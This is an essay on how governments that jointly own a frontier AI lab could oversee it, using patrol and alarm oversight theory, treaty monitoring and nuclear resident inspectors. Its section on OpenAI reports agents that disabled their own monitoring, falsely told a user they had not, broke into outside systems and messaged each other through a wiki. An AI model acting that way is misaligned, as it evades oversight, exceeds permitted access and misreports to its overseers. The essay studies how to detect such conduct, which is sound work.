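# Police-Patrol and Fire-Alarm Oversight of a Multinational AI Lab

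## Two ways for governments to watch a lab they own

Police-patrol oversight and fire-alarm oversight are two ways for a government to monitor an organisation that acts on its behalf. In police-patrol oversight, officials look for problems themselves, whether or not anyone has complained. In fire-alarm oversight, they set up rules and channels for other people to report problems, and they investigate when a report comes in. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz drew the distinction in 1984 to describe how the US Congress supervises federal agencies. Governments that jointly owned and funded a frontier AI laboratory, one that builds the most capable AI models of its day, would face the same choice.

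Suppose ten governments own an AI lab, and its staff are about to start a large training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. The engineers know how earlier, smaller models behaved in testing, which result worried a colleague, which safety check the team shortened to stay on schedule, and how the lab plans to use the new model before anyone outside has seen it. The ministers on the council, where the member governments meet and vote, know only what the lab's director has told them. A few have advisers who could interpret the test results, but none could judge without help whether the run should go ahead.

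### The governments as principals, the lab as agent

Political scientists call this a principal–agent problem. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who usually knows more about it than the principal does. Here the ten governments are the principals and the lab is their agent. Such arrangements are ordinary, and McCubbins's *Abdication or Delegation?* gives the examples of visiting a doctor and sending children to school. People delegate because the agent is better at the job, but that also makes it hard for them to tell whether the agent is doing it well.

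McCubbins distinguishes agency costs from agency losses. Agency costs are the agent's salary and expenses, plus the money and time spent managing and overseeing the agent. Agency losses are what the principal suffers when the agent makes choices the principal would not have wanted. On this account, losses occur when the agent can act without getting consent in advance, the agent and the principal want different things, and the principal has no effective check afterwards.

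The imagined lab could easily meet all three conditions. If the director may start a run without a vote, the council can only react to a model that already exists. The director probably wants a capable model soon, while some of the governments would rather wait. And a council that hired the staff for their expertise is poorly equipped to check their work. Since the losses require all three conditions, removing any one would help. Requiring a vote before each large run deals with the lack of prior consent, careful hiring narrows the difference in aims, and oversight is meant to supply the missing check.

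Magazinnik's *Introduction to the American Political Process* describes a model by Sean Gailmard and John Patty in which government cannot match private pay, so it rewards officials with discretion instead. This motivates "zealots", who care a great deal about policy and want the freedom to shape it, to acquire expertise, but not "slackers", who are there for the salary. Gailmard and Patty conclude that neutral competence does not exist. A public AI lab competing with private companies for researchers would face much the same problem, and its council should expect the people who understand the models best to hold strong views about how fast to go. Those views could lead a manager to skip a check or an engineer to report that it was skipped.

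### What each kind of oversight consists of

McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* responds to a common complaint that Congress neglected its duty to supervise the agencies. Bawn's *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (1994) summarises their answer, which was that Congress does not necessarily lack control just because it appears to put little effort into direct monitoring. Critics had looked for direct monitoring and missed another kind of oversight.

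In a police patrol, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative. It can examine only as much as its staff has time for. It hopes to find and correct violations of its goals, and to discourage others by being seen to look. The tools include reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, sending people into the field and holding hearings. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives the example of annual budget hearings, in which the appropriations subcommittees question agency heads about performance and plans whether or not anyone has complained.

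Fire-alarm oversight takes more work to set up than the name suggests. Congress has to create the rules, procedures and informal practices that let citizens and organised groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of violating Congress's goals, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself. In practice, this means giving outsiders access to information and standing to sue, and helping scattered people act together. McCubbins's main example is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires US agencies to give notice before they make a new policy, take comments from anyone with an interest, deal openly with the evidence and keep a record. These rules give opponents time to object, and make it hard for an agency to present Congress with a finished policy that already has many supporters.

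The Congressional Research Service's example of a fire alarm is from 2014, when news media and the Department of Veterans Affairs' own inspector general reported long waits for care at some veterans' hospitals, and deaths among the patients waiting. Congress investigated and then legislated. The example doesn't fit the category neatly, because an inspector general is a standing official whose job is to look for problems. In this case, the inspector general's patrol served as an alarm for Congress. A multinational lab could set up the same arrangement deliberately.

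At the lab, a patrol would be a permanent staff of inspectors, working for all the member governments, who pick some training runs each year and read the test records. An alarm would be something like a rule that the lab must circulate its plan for every large run some weeks ahead, along with an address where employees and outside experts can write and someone with a duty to investigate.

### Why legislators should prefer alarms

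McCubbins and Schwartz argued in 1984 that Congress would prefer fire-alarm oversight to police patrols. Their argument rests on three assumptions, which Magazinnik lists: both kinds of oversight are available, members of Congress seek credit and avoid blame because they want re-election, and executive agencies act as agents of Congress.

The most obvious reason for legislators to prefer fire alarms is cost. Interest groups and citizens do the watching at their own expense, and legislators spend time only on cases where someone has already found a problem. Legislators also earn the gratitude of constituents whose complaints they answer, whereas a fault found by a patrol may not matter to any voter. Complaints show which breaches hurt people, while a law or mandate is usually vague about which ones are serious. McCubbins adds that alarms are probably more effective at securing compliance,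 because they bring sanctions and rewards aimed at a particular act.

A hypothetical example shows when fire alarms work better than police patrols and when they fail. Suppose an agency makes 200 decisions a year, one of them bad, and inspectors can examine 20 at random. They have a 10% chance of catching the bad one. If people outside the agency feel the effects of each decision, and they notice and complain about a bad one 60% of the time, alarms are six times as likely to catch it, with almost no work by the legislature. If nobody outside can see the decision, alarms catch nothing, while inspectors still have a 10% chance.

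McCubbins and Schwartz explain what is rational for a legislator who wants to keep a seat, which is different from what prevents the most harm. In Congress the two overlap a good deal because the people an agency harms can vote, so they could conclude that the bureaucracy is highly accountable. Governments that own a lab cannot simply assume that the same conclusion applies to the lab.

### What committees do in practice

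If committees prefer alarms, that should show in how they spend their time. Steven Balla and Christopher Deering tested this in *Police Patrols and Fire Alarms* (2013) by classifying congressional hearings as one kind or the other and counting them. Their study is the main empirical challenge to the 1984 argument. MacDonald and McGrath's *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy* (2016) cites it among the evidence that committees spend considerable resources on monitoring agencies, contrary to a lingering belief that they are unwilling to. But the evidence on which kind predominates is mixed. Some years before Balla and Deering's count, McCubbins wrote that recent research showed alarms to be the most common type of congressional oversight.

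A count of hearings is a poor measure of oversight, if Selin and Moore (2023) are right in *Keeping tabs on the executive*. They name Balla and Deering among many scholars who use hearings as a proxy for oversight, and they point out that a hearing is the visible end of a process that runs for months or years. One former staffer told them that "hearings aren't really about oversight, they're about politics." In their opening case, the news organisation ProPublica revealed in 2019 a secret Facebook group in which US border agents joked about migrants' deaths. A House committee investigated for more than two years, drawing on emails, inspector general reports and the work of congressional support agencies, and published its findings in a staff report. It never held a hearing on the group, so a count of hearings would miss what was, by any ordinary reading, an alarm and a response.

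Counts of hearings miss quiet patrols in the same way. Selin and Moore compared three activities of two congressional oversight committees, one in each chamber, from 1999 to 2021: program evaluations by the Government Accountability Office (Congress's audit body), reviews by committee staff, and hearings. The three activities followed different patterns, so the ratio of patrols to alarms in hearings can't be used as the ratio for oversight as a whole. It could be too high or too low.

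MacDonald and McGrath studied congressional hearings from 1946 to 2010. In the first session after one party regained control of both Congress and the presidency, committees held as many oversight hearings as they did under divided government, when the incentive to attack the president's agencies is strongest. In separate data for 1999 to 2011, committees in such first sessions concentrated on agencies whose outlook was close to their own. MacDonald and McGrath attribute this to committees revisiting decisions made under the previous president, now that agency heads would listen. This oversight fits neither metaphor well, because its timing came from a change of power. If ten countries owned a lab, at least one would hold elections almost every year, and a new government may well want to re-examine what its predecessor allowed. It can do so only if the records exist and the right to read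 them does not depend on a fresh complaint.

Legislators evidently do patrol, so there is no good reason to design a lab on the assumption that ministers never will. But an owner needs to know which kind of oversight finds more of the serious trouble, and that can't be inferred from how often each is used. Feinstein argues in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight has a significant impact on how agencies behave, even though Congress is poorly designed to provide it. That is a reason for owners to oversee the lab, but it doesn't settle whether they should patrol or wait for complaints.

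### Deterrence without a complaint

Defenders of the alarm theory argue that counting alarms is a poor test of the system, because alarms work best when nobody has to pull them. If officials expect a complaint, and expect Congress to act on it, they will stay in line beforehand. McCubbins calls this the law of anticipated reactions and borrows the political scientist Barry Weingast's image of a big club behind the door. Bawn accepts that the prospect of alarms alone will deter some agency drift. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, say a little more cautiously that anticipation of an alarm may have a deterrent effect.

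They also describe a version from the courts that resembles an AI lab more closely than the one about interest groups. US appeals courts decide cases in panels of three judges, and the Supreme Court cannot read every case closely. Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller observed that if one judge on the panel shares the Supreme Court's views, that judge's dissent alerts the Court when the other two depart from its doctrine. The other two know this and may follow the doctrine as a result. The potential dissenter is an insider with full information who happens to want what the principal wants. A safety researcher on the lab's staff could play the same part.

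Deterrence depends on the chances that someone notices a violation, that this person reports it, and that the council acts on the report, and a low chance at any step can make it fail. Suppose, using invented figures, that a director gains 10 units, in time or prestige, by skipping a safety check and loses 100 if the council finds out and acts. The director does the check only if the chance of being caught and penalized exceeds 10%. If the chance that someone notices is 50%, the chance of a report is 40%, and the chance that the council acts is 40%, the combined chance is 8%, and the director skips the check. Raising the chance of a report to 60%, say by protecting staff from dismissal, brings the combined chance to 12%, so the same director facing the same penalty does the check.

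Relying on complaints has two weaknesses even when the numbers are favourable. First, fear of a complaint restrains people who know they are doing wrong, but it does much less to restrain a team that sincerely believes its model is safe. Honest error may be the likelier route to disaster in a field where experts are often surprised. Second, the council cannot tell from complaints alone whether deterrence is working. A year without complaints could mean that the lab behaved perfectly, or that nobody able to complain noticed a problem or dared to report it. The council could find out which through a few random inspections.

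MacDonald and McGrath use the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig as an example of a committee responding to an alarm. It also shows deterrence failing, because the prospect of an inquiry did not make the managers of the responsible agency, the Minerals Management Service, careful enough. Investigations found that the agency had failed to balance raising revenue with protecting safety and the environment. Congress reorganised it by law, but only after the spill. A jointly owned lab would have similar duties, since its owners would want it to produce valuable models and to be careful.

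### The labs that people have proposed

No group of governments has yet founded a lab of this kind, but there are detailed plans. In 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published *Building CERN for AI*, named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states fund together. The plan provides for two boards of experts and leaves final control with the members. A group at Oxford published another plan, *Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, in November 2025.

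Expert boards are an obvious way to close the knowledge gap, though they may not close it completely. McCubbins argues that legislators usually get enough information from staff, interest groups and private citizens, but lack a way to judge whether it is true. They don't need to master the technical detail, only to learn enough to infer whether the agency is serving their interests. By that standard, a board's usefulness depends largely on where it gets its facts. Experts who can enter the lab, choose a test and run it again are carrying out police-patrol oversight. If they read only what the director sends them, they are better qualified to assess the director's account but still depend on it. Because the member governments have final control, a warning from either board doesn't stop anything until they decide to act on it.

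A serious objection to building a joint lab is that governments could instead sign a treaty to inspect the labs that already exist. A joint lab adds one more competitor and leaves every other developer as it was, while a treaty could reach all the developers in the countries that signed. Treaty inspectors would also have no stake in the product, whereas governments that have paid for a model and hope to benefit from it may not want to hear that it should stay switched off.

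Ownership solves the problem of access. Owners can write full access into the founding agreement before they hire the first engineer, whereas a treaty body needs the host state's consent, probably after long negotiation over what it may see. The two plans are compatible, since the members could open their own lab to outside inspectors and ask others to do the same. If the aim is to make AI development in general safer, the treaty looks like the more direct instrument, provided that the states with the leading labs would sign it, which is far from certain. Under either plan, somebody has to decide what to inspect and whose complaints to hear. Treaty inspectors, like the owners' inspectors, would also know less than the engineers.

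### Where the lab differs from Congress

Congress already consists of many principals, and McCubbins treats this as a serious weakness in any control that comes after the fact. Overturning an agency's decision by law takes the House, the Senate and usually the president, so an agency that pleases just one of them may be safe. An international council can be worse. If ten governments must agree unanimously before they discipline the lab, the director needs the support of only one to block them. If seven votes are enough, the director needs four supporters, and if a simple majority of six is enough, five. The voting rule therefore determines how effective any alarm can be, however good the evidence behind it, and a director who understands this will look after a few governments especially well. Each government may also leave the work and expense of watching to the other nine.

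The lab also lacks voters who feel its decisions directly. When a veteran cannot see a doctor, the veteran and the family know it, and their representative has good reason to help. Nobody outside the lab feels its decision to begin a training run or to let a new model do research there. A minister who prevented an accident would have trouble proving to anyone at home that it would have happened. Ministers would therefore get little of the credit that makes fire alarms attractive to members of Congress, and there would be little assurance that complaints would point to what matters.

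The complaints that do arrive may also be biased. Cameron and Gordon describe work by the economist Canice Prendergast on agencies that hand out benefits, where clients complain when an official refuses them something but keep quiet when the official grants it, justifiably or not. Companies and ministries waiting for the lab's newest model would protest a delay, but they would be much less likely to protest a release that came too soon.

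Secrecy removes most of the remaining watchers. The alarms in the Administrative Procedure Act work because agencies must announce what they are about to do and keep a public record of why. A frontier lab has good reasons to keep this information secret, since its models and methods are worth stealing and some of its test results could serve as instructions for causing harm. The outsiders who monitor an American agency free of charge would not know that a training run was about to start. The remaining watchers would be the lab's own staff and the experts and officials the governments let in, many of whom will have signed nondisclosure agreements.

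## Listing the risky decisions and who could notice them

A council that plans to rely on complaints has to know, for each risky decision, whether anyone outside the lab would notice it and know whom to blame. Political scientists have studied much the same problem in treaties, because governments that sign them also need to find out what the others are doing in secret.

### When victims can do the watching

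Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, asked why treaties differ so much in how their members learn of violations. Nuclear inspectors make regular visits, most human rights bodies mostly just collect governments' reports on themselves, and enforcement of world trade rules begins only when one state complains about another. Dai started from McCubbins and Schwartz's idea of fire-alarm oversight and divided monitoring into detecting a violation and bringing it to the other members' attention.

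Victims can detect a violation with little effort if two conditions hold. First, its effect must be apparent. An exporter shut out of a foreign market sees its sales fall, but nobody feels the ozone layer getting thinner. Second, its source must be obvious. Fishermen can tell that there are fewer fish, but not which country's fleet took too many. In Dai's term "low-cost monitor", the cost is the effort victims have to make. An environmental group that charters a ship to follow whalers isn't one, even though it costs governments nothing, because it has to go looking for violations.

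Whether anyone exposes a violation depends on whether governments want to protect its victims. States that are victims protect themselves. A government that mistreats its own citizens has a strong incentive to keep quiet. If a violation hurts people or firms in another country, their government will usually take up the case unless that would upset a more important group at home.

Combining the answers gives four arrangements. In the first, governments want to know about violations but the victims can't see them, so a central body does both jobs. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works this way. Neighbours feel no effect from a secret weapons programme until someone tests a bomb, so the members pay the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is similar. Governments that lend through it may lose money if a borrower breaks its loan conditions,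 but they can't observe how fast credit is growing in the borrower's economy, so the IMF's staff go and study it.

In the second arrangement, used for trade, victims detect violations and their governments report them. Firms know when a foreign government has shut them out, but only states may file a complaint. Many potential complaints are never filed because the firm finds the evidence too costly to gather or its government has other priorities.

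Human rights treaties are an example of the third arrangement. The victims know what happened and who did it, but the culprit is their own government, so campaigning organisations have to collect and publish the evidence. Two lawyers founded such a group in Nigeria in 1987, and its staff and volunteers visited 65 prisons to document people held for long periods without trial.

In the fourth arrangement, victims can't detect violations and governments are only partly interested in learning about them. Dai puts environmental treaties here, since a government that dislikes its neighbour's pollution may also want to shelter its own industry. Campaigning organisations then do most of the monitoring that victims and governments would otherwise do. For example, Greenpeace caught Russia dumping low-level nuclear waste in the Sea of Japan. But such groups choose their targets, and Dai considers this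 the least systematic kind of monitoring.

Dai explains which arrangement governments will find worth paying for, but doesn't claim that it catches every violation. Dai picked well-known treaties to illustrate the theory, so they don't test it. *Information & International Agreements* (Koremenos and Raustiala, 2010), which draws on a random sample of nearly 200 treaties, describes another source of information that fits neither patrols nor alarms. States watch each other with their own equipment, such as seismometers that detect underground nuclear tests and satellites that track whaling ships.

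### From treaty-breaking states to a lab

Dai wrote about states that break treaties, but the part of the theory about detection also applies to a lab, because it depends on what people can feel and trace, whoever is responsible. The member governments that own the lab are in one respect better placed than the members of a treaty, because they would have created the lab. Dai notes that international institutions have less leverage over states than Congress has over agencies it created.

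Dai's account is harder to apply to risk. Its victims suffer from the violation itself, and ozone loss does damage whether or not anyone feels it, but a reckless decision at a lab may hurt nobody. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab shortens its safety tests for 20 models and one of them later causes serious harm. All 20 decisions were equally reckless, but 19 of them have no victim, and the other has none until the harm happens.

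Tracing harm also takes two steps, because a victim would have to work out which lab's model was responsible and then which of the lab's decisions allowed the harm. A bank robbed by an AI system might identify the lab with expert help, but it couldn't identify the decision without the lab's records.

The member governments have mixed interests, and people in countries outside the partnership would have no government on the council. An accident at the lab could hurt members directly, so they resemble states that fear a neighbour's bomb. But they also have a stake in the model, like governments protecting an industry. If protecting that stake matters more to them, Dai's theory predicts that they will spend too little on monitoring and leave it to campaigners. Campaigners can partly make up for this at sea, where Greenpeace can follow a ship, but they couldn't observe a training run inside a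 guarded building. A member might use satellites to infer from a data centre's power use that a large computation was under way, but not to learn what the safety tests had found.

Dai says little about insiders because they often have reasons to stay silent. Banks and state-owned firms inside a borrowing country can often see that it is breaking the IMF's conditions, but those conditions hurt them, so they don't report it. Most people who know about nuclear work can't speak openly because the work is secret, and South Africa kept its programme hidden from the public for some twenty years. A lab's employees would have similar reasons to keep quiet. Since few other people could raise an alarm, protecting employees who do matters more at a lab than in most of Dai's cases.

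### Who learned first at OpenAI

OpenAI provides the best recent evidence about who notices trouble at a frontier lab. By 16 October 2026 it had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The four cases OpenAI added that week all dated from June, and the company did not learn of three of them until August or September.

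On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team while making a repair. Another removed the monitoring from a program it was moving, then told the user it had not. Both had taken routine coding instructions as permission. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the two agents were doing internal work and that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. Nobody outside the company felt any effect, so no outsider could have complained, and the public found out because OpenAI chose to disclose what had happened.

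Even when the agents did reach other people's computers, the owners did not always notice. In September the Australian government announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a statistics portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme, and accessed non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The effect was latent, in Dai's terms. The access took place on 18 June. OpenAI says it came across the episode in mid-August while reviewing old activity (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*), and it told the agency responsible on 10 September (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

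Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, noticed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported the break-in and said that the company did not know which model was behind the agents. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after one of its own security alerts led to an investigation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that an internal team had seen early signs of the agents' behaviour in late May, about seven weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI's staff were therefore the first people who could have raised an alarm, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July had not grasped what those signs meant.

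One case points the other way. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, 4 September) reported that agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki for programmers and used it to exchange messages. According to a timeline by the blogger Simon Willison, a human moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam. In late August two outside researchers traced them to OpenAI, partly because many of the agents had given themselves names that suggested the company. OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet, according to people familiar with the matter.

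Outsiders can sometimes detect what a lab has not announced. In this case, detection took researchers who were searching the internet for such activity and agents that had almost identified themselves. The moderator, who came closest to being a victim, had no reason to suspect an AI company. Reuters later reported traces of the agents on other obscure sites, including a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had set up in 2008. The owners of several of these sites did not reply to its reporters, so it isn't clear whether they ever knew about the agents.

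A company's list of its own disclosures can't show how often outsiders see trouble first, since it contains only what the company knows about and has decided to publish. The list may also cover only a small share of incidents. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes. The cases do show that agents can intrude on a government's systems while the only evidence stays in a company's records for months before anyone, even at the company, reads it.

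Outside experts invited by a lab can examine only what the lab lets them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face incident. That period excludes the signs that OpenAI's own team saw in May.

### Six decisions

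The table applies Dai's two conditions to six decisions that a jointly owned lab would have to make. It assumes the founding agreement contains no special duty to give notice. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Internal deployment means using a model inside the lab, for example for research or coding, before or without releasing it to the public.

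| Decision | Who knows | When they first could | Would outsiders feel an effect? | Could they trace it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | Researchers, engineers and the managers who allot computing power | During planning, weeks ahead | Normally not, unless the model reaches outside systems while in training | Rarely, and then to the lab, not to the decision |
| Shortening safety tests | Testing staff, project managers and any outside evaluators | When the schedule changes | Only if the model later fails in a way the tests would have caught | Perhaps to the model, but not to the missing test |
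| Weakening the security of model weights | Security staff and some engineers, or possibly nobody | When someone loosens a control | Not before a theft, and perhaps not after one | Hardly ever |
| Internal deployment | Staff who use or monitor the model | On the first day of use, or during planning | Usually not, unless the model acts outside the lab | Sometimes, but mostly from the lab's own records |
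| Public release | Staff, then everyone | Staff during preparation, outsiders at the announcement | Yes | Users often could, other victims seldom |
| Publication of weights | Staff, then everyone | Staff during preparation, outsiders when the files appear | Yes, through what other people do with the copies | Often not |

**Starting a training run.** The danger usually lies in what the finished model will be able to do, so outsiders feel no harm on the day the run starts. Suppliers of chips or electricity may guess that something large is coming, but they can't tell whether it is wise. However, some of the models behind OpenAI's summer incidents had already found unapproved ways to reach the internet during training in May and June, and an outsider could in principle notice behaviour like that. The complaint would then be about an intrusion, and it would come after the council had lost its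 chance to ask whether the run should begin.

**Shortening safety tests.** Users of a model can't tell whether the lab tested it for three weeks or three days, but an outside evaluator would notice getting less time than expected. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, summarise the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers, which recommends that evaluators have at least twenty business days with a model before its release. It also asks developers to bring in independent evaluators for a new model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. An evaluator who gets five days instead of twenty knows at once that something is wrong. The rule creates a complainant where there would otherwise be none, but only for tests that outsiders run, so the lab could still cut short its internal tests without any evaluator noticing.

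**Weakening the security of model weights.** This may be the hardest of the six to notice. A lab might give more employees access to the weights, or put off a costly security upgrade, and nothing would happen for months. Anyone who then stole the weights would keep quiet. If the thief or a buyer used the model to hurt people, the victims would have no reason to connect the harm with a decision about access rights. Among the existing laws that Kodama and Chen describe, California's requires large developers to publish how they protect their weights and to follow what they publish, and the European code requires its signatories to report a theft within five days. A lapse before any theft might break the developer's published policy, but only people inside the lab would know.

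Even employees might not notice that the controls on weights had been weakened. In the cases of 20 October, agents disabled monitoring without any employee having decided on it. Those agents did not expose weights, but agents could weaken the controls on weights in the same way, and then there might be no person who knew enough to complain. A member government's intelligence service could conceivably find a stolen copy in someone else's hands, but it would still have to reconstruct how the copy got out.

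**Internal deployment.** Many employees would know about an internal deployment because they would be using the model, but a lab has no commercial reason to announce it. When OpenAI paused one in 2026 to build new safeguards, outsiders knew only because the company told them. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by the blogger thezvi, credits OpenAI for pausing and for explaining why in detail. California now requires large developers to send a state office a summary, normally every quarter, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. An outside body therefore gets regular information about internal use, though the developer writes the summary.

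Dai's account of the International Labour Organization (ILO) suggests how to make such summaries more reliable. The ILO has one of the best reporting records among treaty bodies, and Dai attributes this partly to the workers' and employers' representatives who sit beside governments on the committee. These representatives know the facts and can contradict a false report, so governments are less inclined to submit one. Someone who knows how the lab uses its models could have the same effect by speaking directly to the council.

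**Public release.** The fire alarm works roughly as it does for Congress, because users know which product they were using and can complain to the lab, a regulator or a newspaper. They also find failures that testers miss. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures arise only once a model is used in the full range of real situations, and describes how OpenAI looks for them in users' responses. But OpenAI holds those conversations, so the lab may see a pattern before any single user does. People harmed by someone else's use of the model are less able to raise an alarm, because the target of a fraud or a cyberattack sees the attack but may never learn which model the attacker used.

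**Publication of weights.** No decision on the list is more visible once the lab has made it. Researchers anywhere can download the model and test it without permission, which gives them better access than most outside evaluators have to a private model. Harm is hard to trace back to the model, because people can alter their copies and run them on their own machines. When Hugging Face examined the attack of July 2026, it could not tell whether the agents were using a company's hosted model with its safeguards defeated or a model with published weights. The lab can't recall the copies, so a complaint that arrives after publication is of little use for that model, and outsiders can object beforehand only if they know of the plan.

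### Where no outsider would complain

Four of the six decisions have no natural complainant outside the lab: starting a training run, shortening safety tests, weakening the security of model weights, and deploying a model internally. This is clearest for tests and security, where the lab leaves something out and the public has nothing to observe. It is less clear for training and internal deployment, because agents under development have now disturbed outsiders, some of whom noticed. But Hugging Face detected an intruder without knowing that any lab was involved, so it could not have complained that a lab was running tests with reduced safeguards.

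Public release affects many people who would naturally complain, at least among users. Publishing weights is an intermediate case. Experts would notice the decision at once and some would object loudly, but people eventually hurt by a misused copy could seldom say where it came from.

A council can add complainants by rule, as the European code does with evaluators, or by notifying experts it trusts of large runs. These people would know only what the rules required the lab to tell them. If the member governments want to know about the four hidden decisions, Dai's theory points to the nuclear arrangement, in which a central body carries out inspections. Dai also warns against copying nuclear inspection where governments have little wish to find violations, and the member governments could easily fit that description if, as owners, they are impatient for a new model. They would then rely on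 employees to come forward. If an agent switches off a safeguard by itself, there may be no employee who knows, and the first person to notice could be an inspector who reads the logs without waiting for a complaint.

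## Setting up direct monitoring and getting members to pay for it

The council needs its own inspectors inside the lab to learn of the four decisions that no outsider is likely to complain about. The founding agreement has to specify what the inspectors may look at and how often they will be there. It also has to oblige somebody to pay for them, which is difficult even when every member wants the inspections.

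### What inspectors may see

Safety documents, such as test plans, risk assessments and the minutes of the meeting that approved a run, are the easiest material for a lab to hand over. Inspectors need them to check what a team did against what it planned. If a team tested for one week, for example, inspectors can't tell that it stopped early unless they know it had planned three. But the lab's own staff write these documents, and even honest staff can make mistakes.

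Test results give an inspector more direct evidence about the model, provided they include the raw outputs and the tests that staff started but abandoned. People preparing a summary for the council will be tempted to leave both out.

Compute logs record which jobs ran on which machines, and for how long. A large training run uses a lot of computing power whatever the lab calls it, and so does a model that hundreds of employees use every day. An inspector could add up the hours in the logs, subtract those spent on work the council knows about, and ask what the rest were for. The logs are therefore good evidence that a training run or internal deployment took place, but they don't show whether it was wise. Similar records show who can reach the weights. Since some of OpenAI's agents switched off monitoring during routine work, the inspectorate (the standing staff who inspect for all the members)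 should keep its own running copy of the logs on a machine that neither the lab's employees nor its agents can alter.

Interviews reveal what nobody wrote down, such as a result that worried an engineer who was then overruled, but they are of little use when a manager is in the room.

Inspectors with access to the model itself can repeat the lab's tests or run ones the lab never thought of. The lab will probably resist this kind of access most, and with some reason, because an inspector might copy the weights. Inspectors could instead test the model on the lab's machines, without taking a copy. They would still go home knowing what an unreleased model can do, and the members would have to accept that.

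### Living at the lab or visiting it

Suppose, with invented figures, that the lab's large training runs last 30 days, an inspector visits for one day every 90 days, and an inspector who is present during a run with a problem spots it 60% of the time. If the lab schedules its runs without regard to the visits, a given run has a one in three chance (30 ÷ 90) of including a visit, so the chance of catching a problem while the run is under way is 20%. Inspectors who live on site are present for every run, so their chance is 60%.

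The director can also plan around a fixed calendar. A run that starts the day after a visit will finish two months before the next one, so no visit will catch it in progress. Visits on random dates, still averaging one every 90 days, would catch about 18% of problems, even if the director tried to time runs to avoid them. That is slightly less than a fixed calendar catches when the director isn't trying to avoid visits, because random visits sometimes fall close together.

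Another option is to schedule inspections around large runs. The lab would give notice of each run and an inspector would come for it, perhaps at a hold point, where work may not continue without a signature. This gets the 60% with fewer inspectors than a permanent post requires. It depends on the lab declaring its runs, so someone would have to check the declarations against the compute logs afterwards.

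All of this assumes that residents and visitors are equally good at recognising trouble, which may not be true. Residents know what a normal week looks like, but they may stop noticing things they see every day. If the residents in the example recognised a problem only 15% of the time, they would do worse than the quarterly visitor, even though they are present for every run.

### Inspectors who live beside the reactor

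The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at nuclear power plants in 1978. Until then, its inspectors worked from regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants, because preparation, travel and writing up took the rest. Each plant now has at least two residents. They visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check that the company has fixed the faults it recorded. Sometimes they inspect at night or on weekends. Employees can also bring them safety concerns, so residents provide both police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight.

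In an early report to Congress on the programme, the NRC explained that resident inspectors moved around the plant without an escort and got documents themselves. Congress worried that one person might not know enough about every part of a plant, and that daily contact with its staff might make the inspector less objective. The NRC conceded that no resident was qualified in every technical area. It treated residents as generalists and sent specialists to cover areas outside their expertise.

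To protect objectivity, the NRC discourages resident inspectors from social activities that involve plant employees and makes them disclose existing relationships. No resident may stay at one power plant for more than seven years. The NRC's *Change Notice 26-028* (2026) raised the limit for residents at fuel-cycle sites from seven years to ten and added guidance on staying objective. Rotation would be harder at a frontier lab, because an inspector who understands its systems after two years may be very difficult to replace. The lab would also have to keep inspectors from hoping for a job there.

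### What the residents missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked tube in the lid of the reactor vessel when the tube tipped to one side. More than six inches of steel should have held it in place, but acid in the leaking cooling water had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained, and it had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's audit body, the GAO, called the damage the most serious safety issue at a US commercial plant since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

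The corrosion had gone on for at least four years, with NRC inspectors on site throughout and many signs for them to see. Until 1998 the plant lost at most about 0.06 gallons of coolant a minute from untraced leaks. That year the rate rose to as much as 0.8, mostly because of a faulty valve. After the company, FirstEnergy, repaired the valve in 1999, the rate settled between 0.15 and 0.25, still at least double what it had been. Staff had seldom needed to clean the air coolers in the reactor building, but between late 1998 and May 2001 they cleaned boric acid out of them 28 times. Filters on the radiation monitors, which normally lasted a month, clogged hundreds of times, partly with rust. In 1999 NRC inspectors noted these signs in their reports and described them as a "distraction to plant personnel".

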